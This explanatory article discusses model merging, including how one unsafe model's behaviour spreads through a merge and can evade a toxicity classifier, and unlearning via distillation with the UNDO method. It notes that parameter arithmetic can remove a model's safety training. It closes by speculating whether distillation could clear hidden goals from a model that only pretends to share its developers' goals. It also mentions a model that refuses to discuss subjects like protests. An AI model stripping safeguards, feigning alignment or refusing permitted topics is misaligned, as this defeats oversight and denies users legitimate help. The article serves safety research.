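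Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged them into a "soup". Their preferred recipe, the greedy soup, ranks the models by accuracy on held-out images and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if the average does not get worse. They also compared an ensemble, which runs all the models and combines their outputs. These are the percentages of images that each method classified correctly, on ImageNet itself and on five collections of less typical images:

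| Method | ImageNet | Less typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The greedy soup was nearly as accurate as the ensemble but took no more computation to run than a single model. A soup of larger models reached 90.94 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then a record, though the best single model in that experiment was only 0.16 percentage points behind. Models fine-tuned with a high learning rate could move too far from their shared starting point to average well, which is one reason to test each addition.

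Researchers now merge language models for many purposes. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2026), a survey published in September, cites work on merging models for different languages to reduce maintenance costs, and on merging to keep training a model on new data. Researchers have also built a software toolkit, MergeKit, and a benchmark for merging specialised models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that combines parameters to suit an individual user's values.

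### One unsafe model in a merge

Merging can pass on a model's flaws even though no model trains on another's mistakes, because the parameters that produce a mistake go into the merge along with everything else. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* and found that the methods passed on unsafe behaviour as well as expertise.

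A simplified calculation shows how far one model's flaw might spread. Suppose one model complies with 95 per cent of harmful requests and another with 1 per cent, and that averaging their parameters averages the log-odds of complying. The merged model then complies with about 30 per cent. Merging the unsafe model with three safe ones instead gives about 6 per cent, six times the rate of each safe model. In a real network, the result could be better or worse.

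Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat safety as another skill. Some merging methods use example data to decide how much weight each model gets. If the examples cover only medicine, the method will pick the weights that work best for medicine, regardless of how the merged model responds to harmful requests. They therefore generate examples of safe responses and of each model's speciality, and use both to set the weights. They report that the merged models were both safe and skilled. The greedy soup has the same weakness as the original methods, because it tests only accuracy.

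Some of the damage is hard to detect. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merging can produce borderline answers that a toxicity classifier doesn't rate badly enough to reject, even though other measures show that the merged model has moved away from the safest of the original models. The paper's method limits that movement and avoids copying the safest model's worst behaviour, refusing to discuss some subjects, such as protests, at all.

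Merging can also repair a model. Fine-tuning for a particular task often makes a model less safe, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the fine-tuned model with its safer, earlier version reduces this damage while improving performance on the task. However, when *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models with the pretrained versions they were tuned from, scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the pretrained version's share increased, until they levelled off near that version's own score.

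The paper argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the pretrained model alone. Its results fit this claim. For example, scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. But the results cover only two models, and the tiny network above shows that an average of two networks can behave unlike either of them.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that subtracting a large parameter difference to remove bias often makes a model less fluent and less capable, while subtracting a smaller one may leave too much of the bias. Anyone with the right parameter files can also use the same arithmetic to remove a model's safety training.

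### Same outputs, different hidden abilities

Developers sometimes want to remove a specific ability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Training the model to lose that ability without retraining it from scratch is called unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning removes the ability or only hides it.

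Lee and colleagues first trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on the English. To make the bilingual model behave as if it had never seen Korean, they trained it to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. They trained another student the same way, but started it from random parameters.

Both students ended up with almost exactly the same outputs as the oracle. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model soon recovered its Korean, while the one that started from random parameters learned about as slowly as the oracle. Comparing the two students' outputs before this test would not have revealed the difference. The researchers found the same pattern with models that could add and subtract but were supposed to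 forget how to multiply and divide.

In practice a developer has no oracle, because making one means retraining without the unwanted data. So Lee and colleagues also used teachers trained with ordinary unlearning methods. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on multiplication and division problems. Within ten training steps, accuracy on those problems fell from 87 to 1 per cent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 per cent.

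After unlearning multiplication and division, the teacher quickly relearned them when Lee and colleagues retrained it on both. A student trained from random parameters on the teacher's outputs learned them much more slowly with all three unlearning methods, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Training a student this way was least effective in arithmetic with the RMU method, whose teacher still got 7 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62 per cent of the other problems.

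A model that is slow to relearn an ability may still relearn it. Lee and colleagues tried many learning rates and reported whichever restored the most ability. In the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a co-author says that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50 per cent when the learning rate was chosen this way.

### The cost of a fresh start

The students that started from random parameters trained for as many steps as the original model did in pretraining, so the method saved labelling rather than training steps. A developer has to check all the pretraining data to filter it, but Lee and colleagues' unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of it.

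To reduce the computation, they developed UNDO, which only partly erases the unlearned model before distillation:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + αβ × random noise

α controls how much of the old model is removed, and β controls the size of the noise. The damaged model then trains on the undamaged one's outputs until it has recovered the wanted skills. A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but recovering the wanted skills takes more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

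Critics in the discussion thought this was still too much. One calculated that closing even half the gap between ordinary unlearning and full retraining took about 30 per cent of the cost of retraining, and called that "brutally expensive". The authors replied that developers with better distillation methods might do it for less, and that a company already planning to distil a model pays little extra to apply unlearning first.

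UNDO also worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It made hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security harder to recover, but the model lost some general ability, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the damaged model had been retrained:

| α | MMLU score |
|---|---|
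| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would achieve a score of 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues blame the short retraining, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the number Google used for pretraining. That is plausible, since the smaller models needed 20 to 35 per cent of their pretraining data to recover at α = 0.6, but the researchers did not test it at full scale.

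### What parameters and outputs carry

A model's parameters contain everything it has learned, including abilities and flaws that don't show in its outputs. Training on outputs passes on less, which is why the fresh students lacked most of their teachers' hidden abilities, though it can still pass on more than a developer intends.

In the discussion, an author describes a preliminary experiment in which the team deleted the unwanted material from the training text instead of applying unlearning to the teacher. The student learned the unwanted ability anyway. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns and a developer deletes every sentence that mentions the first town. When the teacher processes a sentence about the second town, it may still give the first a high probability, and a student that trains on those probabilities learns about both. Deletion worked better when the team removed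 Korean text from a mixture of Korean and English, probably because the teacher gives Korean words a low probability when it processes English sentences.

A student's earlier training also affects which abilities it has. DeepSeek-R1's students were pretrained Qwen and Llama models, so they kept any hidden abilities those models had, even if R1's outputs never showed them. Lee and colleagues' result applies to students that have never learned the unwanted ability elsewhere.

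In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one author suggests that distillation could also help with a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. A fresh student would learn the good behaviour it sees and might not acquire the hidden goals. The author calls this explanation speculative, and no experiment in the paper tests it. Tang and Yen's experiments give reason for doubt, because the teacher's attitude to harm passed through ordinary answers even to a student from another model family. By contrast, a teacher that answers every multiplication problem with noise gives its student much less to learn from.
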